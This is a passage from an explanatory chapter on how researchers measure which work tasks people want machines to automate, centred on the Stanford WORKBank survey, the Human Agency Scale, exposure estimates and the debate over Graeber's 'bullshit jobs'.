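# Matching automation to what workers want machines to do

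## Tasks, jobs and the question of what workers want

Worker preferences about automation are people's wishes about which parts of their work a machine should do and which parts they want to keep. Economists, sociologists and human-computer interaction researchers study these preferences through surveys, interviews, time diaries and wage data. Workers seldom decide what gets automated, though. Usually one organisation builds a machine because it has become possible, another buys it because it saves money, and workers learn afterwards which of their tasks it now does.

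A *developer* is an organisation or person that makes an AI system or robot, and a *deployer* is an organisation that brings the system into a workplace. For example, a software firm develops charting software and a hospital deploys it. Some firms do both. Amazon builds AI agents (software that carries out multi-step work on a user's behalf) and also uses AI across its own warehouses and customer service, as its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in a June 2025 memo. Developers determine which tasks the system can do, while deployers decide who has to use it and what happens to the time it saves.

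### Why the task and not the job

A *task* is a unit of work within a job, such as recording a patient's vital signs, and a job is a bundle of tasks. People often ask whether AI will replace a whole occupation, such as nursing, but finding out what workers want requires asking about tasks. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) describes a nurse who found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, and recording patients' medical information and vital signs less meaningful. Other nurses may rate these tasks the other way round, but any single answer from this nurse about whether AI should do nursing work would be wrong for one of the two.

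Averaging a worker's ratings across tasks can hide which tasks they want automated. Suppose a nurse rates how much they want each task automated on a scale from 1 to 5, giving record-keeping a 5 and handling test results a 1. The mean is 3, the same as for a colleague who feels lukewarm about both tasks. A manager who sees only the means will treat the two nurses alike, and may well automate the task the first nurse badly wanted to keep. Averaging across workers creates a similar problem, since a mean of 3 for a single task can come from general indifference or from two opposed camps.

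Researchers need a list of tasks to ask workers about, and many take it from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It covers 923 occupations in detail and contains more than 19,000 task statements. The entry for registered nurses on O*NET OnLine, the database's public website, lists 27 tasks, including recording medical information and vital signs, ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests, supervising less-skilled staff, preparing sterile instruments and giving anaesthetics.

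O*NET also groups tasks into broader "detailed work activities", but these are already too coarse to show what workers want automated. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to estimate how much work language models could speed up, notes that casino cashiers and online merchants share the activity of executing financial transactions. The cashier does this in person and the merchant does it at a computer, so there is no reason to expect them to feel the same about handing it over to a machine.

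O*NET's *Task Ratings* file gives each task's importance, relevance and frequency. According to its *Task Statements* file, a task is "core" when its relevance reaches 67 percent and its mean importance reaches 3.0, and "supplemental" otherwise. These ratings describe what the occupation requires. O*NET collects some of its task information from people who hold the job, so it already has a way to ask workers about tasks, but it doesn't ask whether they would like to stop doing them.

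Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that splitting jobs into tasks has drawbacks. A list of tasks may leave out tacit skills that every competent worker needs. One task may contain smaller ones, only some of which a machine could do. Some tasks also depend on others. For example, a nurse adjusting a treatment plan relies on someone having recorded the patient's condition properly. Ghia and colleagues add that work which feels pointless to the person doing it may still serve compliance or accountability. The task is the right unit for asking workers what they want automated, but people apply for, get paid for and lose jobs, so a plan made task by task must eventually consider the whole job.

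### Automation, augmentation and two five-point scales

*Automation* means that a machine does a task with little or no human involvement. *Augmentation* means that a machine helps with a task while a person keeps the main responsibility. For example, software automates the recording of a patient's vital signs if it reads the monitors and files the entry unaided, but it augments the nurse's work if it drafts an entry that the nurse checks, corrects and signs.

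The line between automation and augmentation is blurry, and where it falls depends on what a researcher is classifying. In its June report on Claude use, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, sorts conversations into five types and groups the types into automation and augmentation. "Translate this document" counts as automation. So does asking for an edit to an email and then for a more casual version, which Anthropic calls a feedback loop, even though the user gave an opinion on the first edit. This method describes what people did with a tool they already had.

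*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Human Agency Scale, which describes tasks, for a Stanford survey of US workers. The survey also included a question about *automation desire*, meaning how much a worker wants a machine to do a given task for them. Both measures have five points.

| Score | Automation desire | Human Agency Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not at all | H1: the AI does the whole task alone |
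| 2 | Slightly | H2: the AI works best with a little human input |
| 3 | Moderately | H3: human and AI are equal partners and beat either alone |
| 4 | A lot | H4: the AI cannot complete the task without human input |
| 5 | Entirely | H5: the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement |

The scales run in opposite directions, so a worker who wants to hand off a task entirely would score it 5 for desire and, most likely, H1. Shao and colleagues treat H1 and H2 as levels for automation and H3 to H5 as levels for augmentation, and they stress that a higher level is not a better one.

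The two questions also differ in that one is about what workers want and the other is about what they think the task needs. For automation desire, respondents suppose that an AI system can do the task completely, and then say how much they want it to. For the agency scale, they say how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A nurse could think that a machine needs no help with test results and still want to keep interpreting them. Shao and colleagues call the answer to the agency question the worker's *desired* level of agency, whereas Ghia and colleagues, who reused the question, call it the *required* level, which is closer to the question's wording.

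Smaller differences in wording matter too. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asks how much *of the task* people would want an AI system to do. A middling answer there means part of the task, whereas a middling answer to the Stanford question could also mean a half-hearted wish to hand over all of it. The 2026 study then asks people with strong views in either direction for their reasons, without which a score is hard to act on.

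### What machines can do, what pays, and what workers want

Much of the research on AI and jobs concerns *exposure*, an estimate of how far current or near-term AI could do or speed up a task, whether or not anyone wants it to. Later work often starts from the definition by Eloundou and colleagues, which counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would cut the time a person needs by at least half at equal quality. For example, if a nurse spends 20 minutes on a set of records and the software could bring that down to 10, the task is exposed. Their rubric labels a task E1 if a chatbot alone could halve the time, E2 if additional software would be needed, and E0 otherwise.

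In that rubric, "equal quality" means that a third party, typically whoever receives the work, would not notice or care that a language model had helped. The worker might care a great deal, but the score does not count this. Workers also did not do most of the scoring. The researchers, a group of annotators who knew language models well, and GPT-4 applied the rubric, and the researchers concede that good labels would require people who do the jobs or know them in depth.

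In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account of where the time goes. They simulate a worker who completes a task with a chatbot, and record the usual time for each step and the time the chatbot saves. This newer method is an improvement because other researchers can inspect the reasoning behind every estimate. But the final result is still an estimate of time, based on a simulated worker.

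Exposure also does not determine how AI will affect workers. Eloundou and colleagues define it without separating cases where AI helps a worker from cases where it displaces one, and Wan and colleagues write that it guarantees neither higher productivity nor job losses. Anthropic distinguishes theoretical exposure (the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do) from observed exposure (the share that people already do with Claude) and reported exposure (the share that workers themselves think AI could do alone today). Reported exposure can be mistaken for a preference because it comes from workers, but a worker may think AI could do a task without wanting it to.

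Firms, meanwhile, look for automation that saves money. They can compare the price of a system with the wages and hours it would save without knowing whether anyone enjoys the work. Sometimes firms and workers want the same task automated, since a tedious task that takes many hours is both expensive and disliked. But workers may hate a task that is too rare to justify a product, or love one that is the firm's largest expense. Shao and colleagues make a related complaint about research, which they say tends to concentrate on a few profitable kinds of work, such as coding, without much attention to what workers value.

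Data on chatbot use do not measure what workers want automated. They cover only people who have the tools, doing what the tools can already do, sometimes because a manager told them to. A nurse who would love to be rid of record-keeping, but whose hospital has no suitable software, does not appear in these data.

### Three kinds of reason for keeping a task

Two workers can both score a task 1 and need quite different things from their employer.

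Workers sometimes want to keep a task because their pay and job security depend on it. A nurse may want to keep interpreting tests because that skill justifies the salary and makes the hospital reluctant to cut nursing posts. If the hospital could credibly guarantee the wage and the post, the nurse would no longer object to automating the task.

Other reasons come from the experience of doing the task. It may be absorbing, leave room for judgment, or bring the worker into contact with people they like. Guaranteeing workers' pay would not address these reasons. Anthropic makes roughly the same distinction in a survey of Claude users, asking about pay, job security and the ability to find a new job on one side, and about meaning, autonomy and human interaction on the other.

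A task can also affect how workers are seen, both by others and by themselves. Interpreting tests marks a nurse as a clinician to colleagues, to patients and perhaps most of all to the nurse. A task can also be a source of embarrassment, and one of the statements that Ghia and colleagues put to workers is that they would be embarrassed to explain the task to someone outside their field. Sociologists use the term *dirty work* for work that others regard as physically, socially or morally tainted, though the people who do it may not see it that way.

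It helps to know which kind of reason applies, because a remedy for one can make another worse. Suppose the hospital keeps the nurse's post and salary but has software draft every interpretation for the nurse to sign. The nurse's income is safe, and the nurse is still a clinician on paper. But a nurse who valued the thinking has lost that part of the work and is still responsible for the interpretations.

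One common objection, "I don't trust the machine to get it right," belongs to none of these kinds. It is a prediction about the machine, though it sounds like a wish to keep the task, and a better machine could remove the objection. The Stanford question is meant to set this worry aside by having people assume that the AI can do the task completely, but respondents may not manage to assume this.

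### The promise about drudgery

People have long promised that machines will take the drudgery and leave people the good work. In his 1891 essay *The Soul of Man Under Socialism*, Oscar Wilde wanted machinery to do "all monotonous, dull labour", including working the coal mines, stoking the steamers and cleaning the streets. But he argued that machinery would serve people only "under proper conditions", because while one man owned the machine that did the work of five hundred, the five hundred went hungry.

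Modern versions are often less careful about the condition. Jassy told Amazon's employees that agents would let them focus less on rote work and make their jobs "even more exciting and fun than they are today". In the same memo, he said he expected efficiency gains from AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. Both predictions can come true if some employees' jobs improve while others' are cut.

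The promise of freeing workers from drudgery rests on four assumptions that can be tested against evidence. The first is that somebody has identified the drudgery correctly, though Ghia and colleagues point out that little is known about how workers themselves pick out the tasks to automate. The second is that machines will take those tasks, and not simply the ones that are easiest or most profitable to automate. The third is that the freed hours will go to better work, though an employer might instead fill them with more of the remaining tasks or cut them from the payroll. The fourth is that drudgery does nothing for the person doing it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI promises to free workers from grunt work*, reports that some psychologists dispute this because they think the brain needs mindless tasks to recover.

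A fair test would compare the tasks workers wanted automated with the tasks that were automated, and *job quality* (pay, security, safety, autonomy, variety, meaning and relationships) before and after. If automation removes tasks workers valued as readily as tasks they hated, or if the remaining workers' jobs get worse, the promise has failed in that workplace, however much money the system saved.

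### From asking to deciding

Finding out what workers want, and then acting on it, takes roughly these steps:

1. Ask the people who do the job, one task at a time, what they would hand over and what they would keep, and why.
2. Check the labels that outsiders put on work ("dull", "dirty", "dangerous") against the experience of those who do it.
3. Price the preference. One measure is *willingness to pay*, the wage a worker would give up to gain or avoid some feature of a job.
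4. Correct for the ways in which answers mislead. A respondent who fears for the job, for example, may not answer honestly.
5. Build the systems that workers want from among those a developer could build.
6. Redesign the job around the tasks that remain, and measure what happened to its quality.
7. Share the decision through *worker voice*, which covers any means by which workers influence decisions at work, from consultation to a legal veto.
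8. Settle the conflicts. Employers, customers and other workers may want something different from the person who does the task. The nurse's record-keeping also belongs, in a sense, to the patient and to the doctor on the next shift.

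## Asking workers about each task

Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues surveyed US workers about individual tasks and published the answers in a database called WORKBank. It holds ratings of 844 tasks from 1,500 people in 104 occupations. Several later studies reuse the survey's questions or data. Anyone planning a similar survey, even in a single hospital, must also decide which tasks to list, who may rate them, and how to combine the answers into one score.

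### How the survey worked

The researchers started from release 29.2 of O*NET, which had 18,796 task statements. They wanted only tasks that an AI agent could do without acting physically, so they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether each job mainly involves using computers and whether a worker can finish each task on one. They also dropped tasks that people do less than once a month. That left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations.

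GPT-4o saw only the occupation's name when it answered the question about the job, and a "no" removed all of that occupation's tasks. For example, nurses record vital signs on a computer but spend much of a shift at the bedside, so a "no" for nursing would remove the record-keeping along with the injections.

The team then recruited 1,678 people. Of these, 1,060 came through Prolific (a website that pays people to take part in research), 184 through the freelance marketplace Upwork, and 434 through LinkedIn and flyers. The team kept only the occupations with at least ten respondents, which reduced the number of occupations from 287 to 104.

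Each participant began by answering five open questions aloud: what they do for work, which tasks fill their time, which tools they use, how they do their three most time-consuming tasks, and how they imagine using AI in their daily work. The survey software recorded the answers, and participants could correct the transcripts. Speaking is quicker than typing, and the researchers hoped it would get people thinking about their working day before they rated anything.

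Participants then answered questions about tasks from their own occupation. They first said whether they had ever done the task, and skipped it if they had not, which kept out guesses about other people's work. For each task they had done, they described themselves as novices, average or experts, estimated how much of their time it took, and rated how close it was to their core skills.

They then answered three questions on five-point scales:

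1. If an AI could do the task completely, how worried would they be about being replaced?
2. Leaving salary aside, how much do they enjoy the task?
3. If an AI could do the task completely, how much do they want it to?

The third question measures automation desire. Shao and colleagues first asked about job loss and enjoyment so that workers would consider both before giving a rating. Every participant saw both of these earlier questions, so the survey cannot show how much they changed the ratings.

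Participants also rated how much the task involves physical action, uncertainty or high stakes, expertise, and dealing with people. They then used the Human Agency Scale to rate how much collaboration between worker and AI the task would need.

### From eight answers to one score

One WORKBank task for credit analysts is studying credit data and financial statements to judge how risky a loan would be. Suppose ten credit analysts take the survey and two skip this task because they have never done it. The table shows fictional answers from the other eight.

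| Analyst | Worry about job | Enjoyment | Automation desire | Collaboration needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 | H4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | H3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 | H2 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 4 | H3 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | H3 |
| F | 4 | 4 | 2 | H4 |
| G | 3 | 5 | 2 | H5 |
| H | 5 | 4 | 1 | H2 |

The eight desire ratings add up to 25, so their mean is 3.125. Shao and colleagues call workers' attitude to a task positive when the mean is above 3, so this task would count as one workers want automated. For the Human Agency Scale they took a vote instead of a mean, and H3 wins here with three of the eight votes.

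If analyst D had answered 3 instead of 4, the mean would have been exactly 3 and the task would not have counted. The standard error, which estimates how much the mean would vary between groups of eight analysts, is about 0.5 in this example. Eight is a realistic number of raters, since the survey collected 7,016 task ratings, an average of at most 8.3 for each of the 844 tasks.

Individual scores seem to be noisy. The researchers fitted a model that separates variation in desire ratings between tasks from the remaining variation, after allowing for workers' demographics and attitudes to AI. The variance between tasks was 0.066 and the remaining variance was 1.254. The task therefore accounts for 0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254), or 5 percent, of the variance in individual ratings after these adjustments.

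Averaging eight ratings cuts the remaining variance from 1.254 to 1.254 / 8, or about 0.157. The variance between tasks is 0.066, so on these figures only about 30 percent of the variation among eight-person averages, 0.066 / (0.066 + 0.157), reflects real differences between tasks. The rest reflects who happened to answer.

Shao and colleagues regard the 5 percent as a real signal. When they reran the model on 238 tasks where raters agreed closely and the mean rating was far from the overall average, the share rose to about 40 percent. Picking tasks for agreement almost guarantees a higher figure, so this is weaker support than it looks. WORKBank is better evidence about broad patterns across hundreds of tasks than about any one task, and an employer should ask its own staff before acting on a single score.

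### What the workers wanted

Workers' mean desire for automation was above 3 for 46.1 percent of the tasks. Only 7.11 percent of tasks averaged 4 or more and 6.16 percent averaged 2 or less, so about 87 percent fell in between. Because workers doing the same task differed so much, many of these middle averages probably reflect disagreement more than indifference.

These are some of the tasks near the top and bottom of the ranking:

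| Occupation | Task | Mean desire |
|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers | Scheduling appointments with clients | 5.00 |
| Payroll clerks | Recording pay adjustments after earlier errors | 4.60 |
| Logistics analysts | Using analytic methods to understand or predict operations | 4.33 |
| Computer research scientists | Preparing and monitoring budgets | 4.17 |
| Graphic designers | Creating designs and sample layouts | 1.78 |
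| Librarians | Classifying and cataloguing books and other materials | 1.67 |
| Editors | Writing stories, articles or newsletters | 1.60 |
| Logistics analysts | Contacting vendors to check that materials are available | 1.50 |
| Travel clerks | Tracing customers' lost baggage | 1.50 |

Logistics analysts appear at both ends. They want a machine to do the analysis, but they want to keep the phone calls. An outsider would probably have picked the phone calls as the drudgery, and perhaps the cataloguing and the lost baggage too. Few people rated each task, though, so chance affects the extreme scores most, and some of them would move towards the middle if more people answered.

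Arts, design and media stood out among the sectors, with only 17.1 percent of tasks rated above 3. The interviews suggest that workers in these fields were not rejecting AI altogether. One art director wanted AI to make the workflow less "repetitive and tedious" but added, "No content creation."

Participants who rated a task 3 or higher could tick reasons for wanting it automated. They ticked freeing up time for higher-value work in 69.4 percent of these answers, the task being repetitive in 46.6 percent, improving the quality of their work in 46.6 percent, and the task being stressful in 25.5 percent. The other two boxes were for difficult tasks and for handling more output. There was no box for people who only wanted to finish earlier, which may have raised the figure for higher-value work.

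In the interviews, 28.0 percent of participants voiced a fear or another negative feeling when asked how they envisioned using AI. The researchers used a language model to group these remarks by topic and checked the groups by hand. Among the people who voiced a concern, 45.0 percent doubted AI's accuracy or reliability, 23.0 percent feared losing their jobs, and 16.3 percent were concerned that it lacked human qualities. Those figures are about 13, 6 and 5 percent of everyone surveyed. They are probably too low, since the question did not ask about fears.

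*What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (Stanford HAI, 2025), the university's own summary of the study, gets these denominators wrong. It gives the 45 and 23 percent as shares of all the workers surveyed. It also states that 45.2 percent of respondents wanted an equal partnership with AI, but that figure is a share of occupations. H3, the level for equal partnership, was the most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only occupation in which H5, continuous human involvement, was the most common answer.

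### "Needed" and "wanted"

Shao and colleagues report H3 as the level that workers *desire*, although the question asked what would be "needed". The surrounding questions further encourage people to assess the task rather than say what they want. Just before answering, participants rated how much the task depends on expertise, judgment and dealing with people. Anyone who chose H3 or higher was then asked why collaboration would be needed, and almost all the reasons listed were features of the task.

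In the fictional example, analyst A wants to hand the task over entirely (5) but thinks the machine would need considerable help (H4). Analyst H thinks the machine would need little help (H2) but does not want it to do the task at all (1). If a developer read the agency column as what the analysts want, analyst A would get a system that needs constant attention, and analyst H would get one that does most of the task itself.

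The comparison with AI experts, who rated the same tasks, has the same problem. Workers chose a higher level than the experts on 47.5 percent of tasks, and the researchers conclude that workers want more agency than is technically necessary. But the two groups may instead have disagreed about what AI can do.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* offers a partial check, because its survey asked separately how much collaboration a task needs and how much people would want the AI to take the lead. If "needed" were a good stand-in for "wanted", people who thought a task needed a lot of collaboration should have wanted less of it automated. In the study's model, each extra point of needed collaboration was associated with 0.01 more desired automation on a five-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero, while each extra point of desired AI leadership was associated with 0.20 more. The model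 adjusted for leadership, trust and many other factors, which may have absorbed part of the link, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The interviews give the H3 result some independent support. Most workers said they wanted to collaborate with AI or were open to it. About 23 percent pictured an AI with a specific role, such as checking quality reports, and another 23 percent pictured a general assistant. Full automation of some part of their work was mentioned by 16.5 percent. Many workers probably want a partnership, then, but the figure of 47 occupations doesn't measure how many.

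Later researchers have repeated the confusion. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) asked workers the question with "needed" in it but presents their answers as desired levels of collaboration. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which proposes a way to weight the items in AI benchmarks, uses the Stanford ratings to measure worker welfare and describes them as the human involvement workers "would like to retain".

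A better survey would first ask workers, "How much would this system need you to do the task well?" It would then measure their preference by asking, "If it did not need you, how involved would you still want to be?"

### An imaginary machine and a movable line

The desire question asks people to assume a machine that does the task completely, so a high score is evidence of demand for a system that works. A payroll clerk who would love a flawless system for correcting pay errors may not want one that gets one correction in fifty wrong and leaves the clerk to find it. Before installing a real system, a deployer needs to ask again, stating the error rate and who will be responsible for the errors.

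Distrust was the most common concern in the interviews, which took place shortly before people rated their tasks. Anyone still thinking about the mistakes of a chatbot they had used would have rated their desire for automation lower than if they had taken the question as intended. The question also left out what would happen to the worker's hours or pay, so people had to make their own assumptions.

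The wording of the desire scale also affects which answers count as positive, because a 3 means "moderately", a fairly clear wish rather than a neutral point. Workers can't register opposition on the scale, so one who doesn't care about a change and one who strongly opposes it both answer 1. A low score therefore shows a lack of desire, and showing resistance requires other evidence.

Researchers using the same data have chosen different cut-offs for which tasks workers want automated. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, used scores above 3 to pick the work on which to test AI agents, as Shao and colleagues did when they counted positive attitudes. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* sets the cut-off at 3.5. Raising it from just above 3 to 4 shrinks the share of wanted tasks from 46.1 to 7.11 percent, so any report of "what workers want automated" should give the cut-off along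 with the percentage.

The Stanford survey counted a task as wanted if its average rating was above 3, but it asked for reasons from everyone who answered 3 or more, including lukewarm people like analyst E. It didn't ask people who answered 1 or 2 for their reasons, so WORKBank has detailed tick-box data on why workers would give tasks up and no such data on why they would keep them. The survey behind *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked for reasons at both ends of the scale. It skipped people who chose the midpoint because either list of reasons might have forced them into a position they had not taken.

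### Repeats and borrowings since 2025

By mid-2026 the Stanford team had not announced a second round. On their project website, Shao and colleagues list the 2026 uses of the original data, including JobBench and a feature in that year's AI Index Report, but no new survey. Several researchers have reused the questions, however:

- Ghia and colleagues adapted both the desire and the agency question, as two of 19 items that workers answered about each task. The others covered how pointless the task felt and how workers wanted an AI agent to behave.
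- In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, developers answered the agency question as well as workers, so that the researchers could compare the two groups.
- *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the Human Agency Scale to 12 study tasks, such as formatting citations and debugging code, among online graduate students in computer science.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* comes closest in date and wording to an update of Stanford's survey. Between April and July 2026, 289 US adults each rated nine scenarios, drawn from 45 that covered work, travel, health, money and other parts of life. For workplace scenarios, the mean desire was 1.96 on a scale from 0 to 4, equivalent to 2.96 on Stanford's scale from 1 to 5. Respondents chose to hand over the entire task in 11.1 percent of these answers.

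The result is consistent with the middling findings from 2025, but it cannot show whether attitudes have changed. All respondents had used AI, and 62 percent felt positive about it. The survey also did not screen for familiarity with the tasks, so people who had never done a task rated it hypothetically.

A proper repeat would be valuable because opinions about AI can quickly become outdated. A mathematician told the Stanford team in 2025 that AI was "useless at this moment", which would be hard to defend now. The desire ratings should age more slowly than such remarks because respondents had to assume a perfect machine, but nobody has tested this.

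### What the survey left out

O*NET does not list everything that workers do, so the survey left out some tasks. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, reports on TaskNet, a newer Stanford project that built task lists for six occupations from interviews with 132 workers. The researchers found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET, or about 13 per occupation. A survey can't measure whether workers want to be rid of a task it doesn't list. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that O*NET will miss new tasks that arrive with AI, and suggest searching their interview transcripts for them. An employer running its own survey can more simply ask staff to correct the task list before anyone rates it.

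The biggest gap is physical work. The survey was about software, so physical tasks were deliberately filtered out, and the Prolific recruits all used a computer or mobile device for at least a quarter of their work. WORKBank therefore has no data on tasks such as lifting patients, picking fruit, cleaning offices or stacking shelves. The 46.1 percent figure covers only computer tasks in 104 occupations, so it does not show what workers in general want from machines.

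The nearest large survey on physical tasks is about the home. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a standard set of simulated chores for testing robots, and was meant to include the chores people would most like robots to do. The researchers gathered activities from time-use surveys, which record how people spend their days, and from the how-to website WikiHow. They then asked 1,461 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to "rate how much you want a robot to do this activity for you" on a scale from 1 to 10. The survey collected 50 ratings for each of 2,090 activities, several times as many per task as WORKBank has.

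Tedious chores such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and recreation such as playing games scored lowest. The average score was 5.16. The researchers had also asked the question with "assistant" and "automation" in place of "robot", and found no statistically significant difference in the answers.

The household survey has flaws similar to Stanford's. The question asked what people *want*, but the scale ran from "less beneficial" to "most beneficial", and someone can think a robot cook would be beneficial and still want to make dinner themselves. Before the survey, the researchers also removed activities their simulator could not handle, including steaming clothes, because of the physics, and anything involving other people or live animals. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether people want a robot to bathe a child or help an elderly parent out of bed.

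Preferences about housework also do not carry over to people who do the same work for wages. Someone who has a robot scrub their own bathroom floor keeps the time it saves, while a hotel cleaner may dislike scrubbing just as much but could lose paid hours.

In *Why Automate This?*, Ray, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2025) compared the household ratings of which activities people want robots to take over with US government data on how long people spend on each kind of activity and how they feel while doing it. Time spent did not predict the wish for a robot. Activities that made people less happy or caused more pain ranked higher, while tiredness and sadness made no clear difference. The robot ratings came from a different group of people than the data on time and feelings, so the analysis can compare activities but cannot show why any one person wants a robot for a task. Still, it suggests that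 a developer who picks chores by the hours they take will often pick the wrong ones.

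## Finding out which tasks people value doing

The Stanford survey asked workers how much they enjoyed each task, but enjoyment is only part of what a task means to someone. A nurse can dislike recording vital signs and still consider it one of the most useful parts of a shift. Other researchers have asked whether a task feels pointless, whether it feels central to the worker's profession, and how responsible the worker feels for the result. The answers help explain why people would hand over some tasks and keep others, though they only loosely predict what any one person wants.

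### A scale for pointless tasks

Ghia and colleagues wrote five statements to measure how pointless a task feels, which they call its "perceived bullshitness". Workers rate their agreement with each on a five-point scale.

| What the statement covers | Wording |
|---|---|
| Pointlessness | "The task feels pointless" |
| Bureaucracy | "I perform this task only to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances" |
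| Embarrassment | "I would be embarrassed to explain this task to someone outside my field" |
| Necessity | "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change" |
| Contribution | "This task does not contribute to the goals of my organization" |

The researchers screened US workers on Prolific to find people who knew at least one O*NET task from their own occupation very well. They then kept only the tasks that at least three of these people knew well, which left 202 workers and 171 computer-based tasks in 22 occupations. The workers gave 620 ratings, an average of about 3.6 per task.

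Adding up five answers only makes sense if they measure the same thing. Ghia and colleagues checked this with a factor analysis, which looks for a common pattern behind the answers, and found that a single factor accounted for 59.7 percent of the variation. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the items agree more closely, was 0.877. These are good figures for a short scale, but they don't prove that the common pattern is pointlessness, because someone who just hates a task might also agree with all five statements.

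Suppose a loan officer rates processing loan applications and answers 3 for pointlessness, 4 for bureaucracy, 2 for embarrassment, 1 for necessity and 2 for contribution. The mean is 2.4. Ghia and colleagues used a weighted score, but a plain mean is a reasonable substitute because all five items contributed strongly. The separate answers are also useful because they show that this loan officer thinks something important would go wrong without the task, but resents the paperwork. Cutting the number of forms might help more than having a machine fill them in.

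Workers who found a task more pointless wanted more of it automated. An increase of one standard deviation in the pointlessness score was associated with a 0.39-point increase in desire for automation on the five-point scale (95 percent confidence interval, 0.30 to 0.48). Workers one standard deviation above the average pointlessness score would therefore rate their desire for automation about 0.8 points higher than workers one standard deviation below it.

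The statistical model includes a separate term for each task, so it mostly compares people who rated the same task. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how workers differ than about how tasks differ. Workers who think a task is more pointless than their peers do are keener to be rid of it, but this doesn't show that an employer could use the study to list pointless tasks to automate. With fewer than four raters per task, such a list would be unreliable anyway.

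Ghia and colleagues also found that the more pointless workers found a task, the less human involvement they thought it needed, by 0.216 points per standard deviation of pointlessness. They conclude that these tasks are promising targets for AI, but acknowledge that they measured perceived feasibility, not what machines can do. The same people gave both ratings in the same survey, and someone who is sick of a task may underestimate the care it takes.

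### Graeber's claim and the surveys against it

The five statements come from a theory that has fared badly in large surveys. The anthropologist David Graeber proposed it in a 2013 essay and a 2018 book, *Bullshit Jobs*. He defined a bullshit job as paid work so pointless or harmful that even the person doing it cannot justify it, although they feel obliged to pretend otherwise. He did not count cleaning and refuse collection, which he considered badly paid but clearly useful. He expected pointless jobs to be mainly office jobs, such as those of corporate lawyers, lobbyists and administrators.

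Graeber relied heavily on a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37 percent of British workers said their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world. He argued that the true figure was higher. If 37 percent of jobs are pointless, and 37 percent of the remaining 63 percent exist to support them, that adds another 23 points, for a total of about 60 percent.

Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2021), in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'*, point out that this breaks Graeber's own rule that workers are the best judges of their jobs. Any supporting worker who thought the job pointless was already in the 37 percent. They also argue that the YouGov question sets a very high bar. A shoe seller may not claim to make a meaningful contribution to the world, but may still feel useful to customers. Soffia and colleagues compare the poll with analyses by Dur and van Lent (2019) and Dekker (2018), and with their own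 figures. The share of dissatisfied British workers varies enormously with the question:

| What the survey asked | Share answering negatively |
|---|---|
| Whether the job makes a meaningful contribution to the world (YouGov) | 37% |
| Whether the job is useful to society (Dur and van Lent) | 10% |
| Whether they doubt the importance of their work (Dekker) | 9% |
| How often they have the feeling of doing useful work (Soffia and colleagues, UK and Ireland) | 5.6% |

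Soffia and colleagues used the European Working Conditions Survey, which is based on home interviews with a representative sample of workers. They counted a job as useless if the worker rarely or never felt they were doing useful work. In 2015 this applied to 4.8 percent of nearly 30,000 employees across the 28 countries then in the EU, down from 7.2 percent in 2005. The ranking of occupations was also inconsistent with Graeber's account. The share was 1.3 percent among legal, social and cultural professionals, 8.1 percent among cleaners, 9.7 percent among refuse and similar workers, and 15.2 percent among labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport.

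This measure is lenient because it counts people who only sometimes felt useful as having useful jobs. It also doesn't separate usefulness to a client from usefulness to the public, so a lobbyist can feel useful without believing that the work does the public any good. A stricter cut-off would raise the share of jobs counted as not useful above 4.8 percent. But the leniency doesn't explain why cleaners were less likely than lawyers to feel useful, or why that share fell over ten years while the question stayed the same.

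Soffia and colleagues think that people often feel useless because of how their workplace treats them. Of nearly 60 job features, those most closely associated with feeling useful were having a boss who respects you (a correlation of 0.32), being able to apply your own ideas (0.32), having a boss who supports your development (0.30) and having enough time to get the job done (0.29). These correlations are moderate and come from a single point in time, so they cannot show what causes what. British workers who felt useless scored 49 on a wellbeing index, against 65 for the others, and the researchers acknowledge that poor mental health may make people underrate their own work. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the study, Burchell said that Graeber was "way off the mark" about how common useless jobs are, but right to connect people's attitudes to their jobs with their wellbeing.

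The failure of Graeber's numbers need not invalidate Ghia and colleagues' scale, because a worker whose job feels useful overall may still have tasks that feel like a waste of time. But the work on alienation changes how a manager should respond to a high score. If a task feels pointless because workers are rushed or disrespected, automating it leaves the cause in place. It would be sensible to ask first whether staff have time to do the task properly and whether anyone tells them what became of the result.

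### Whether AI reaches the enjoyable tasks

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* compares how workers experience tasks with high and low exposure to AI. It concludes that AI may be reaching the creative and enjoyable tasks, though people often expect machines to take the dull work first.

The exposure measure comes from patents. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) compared 17,879 O*NET task descriptions with 24,758 AI patents filed in the United States between 2015 and 2022. *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025), a related study, explains how this kind of matching works. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, then finds the patent abstract closest to each task. The 2025 study counted a task as affected if its best match was in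 the top 10 percent, while *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* used the top 25 percent.

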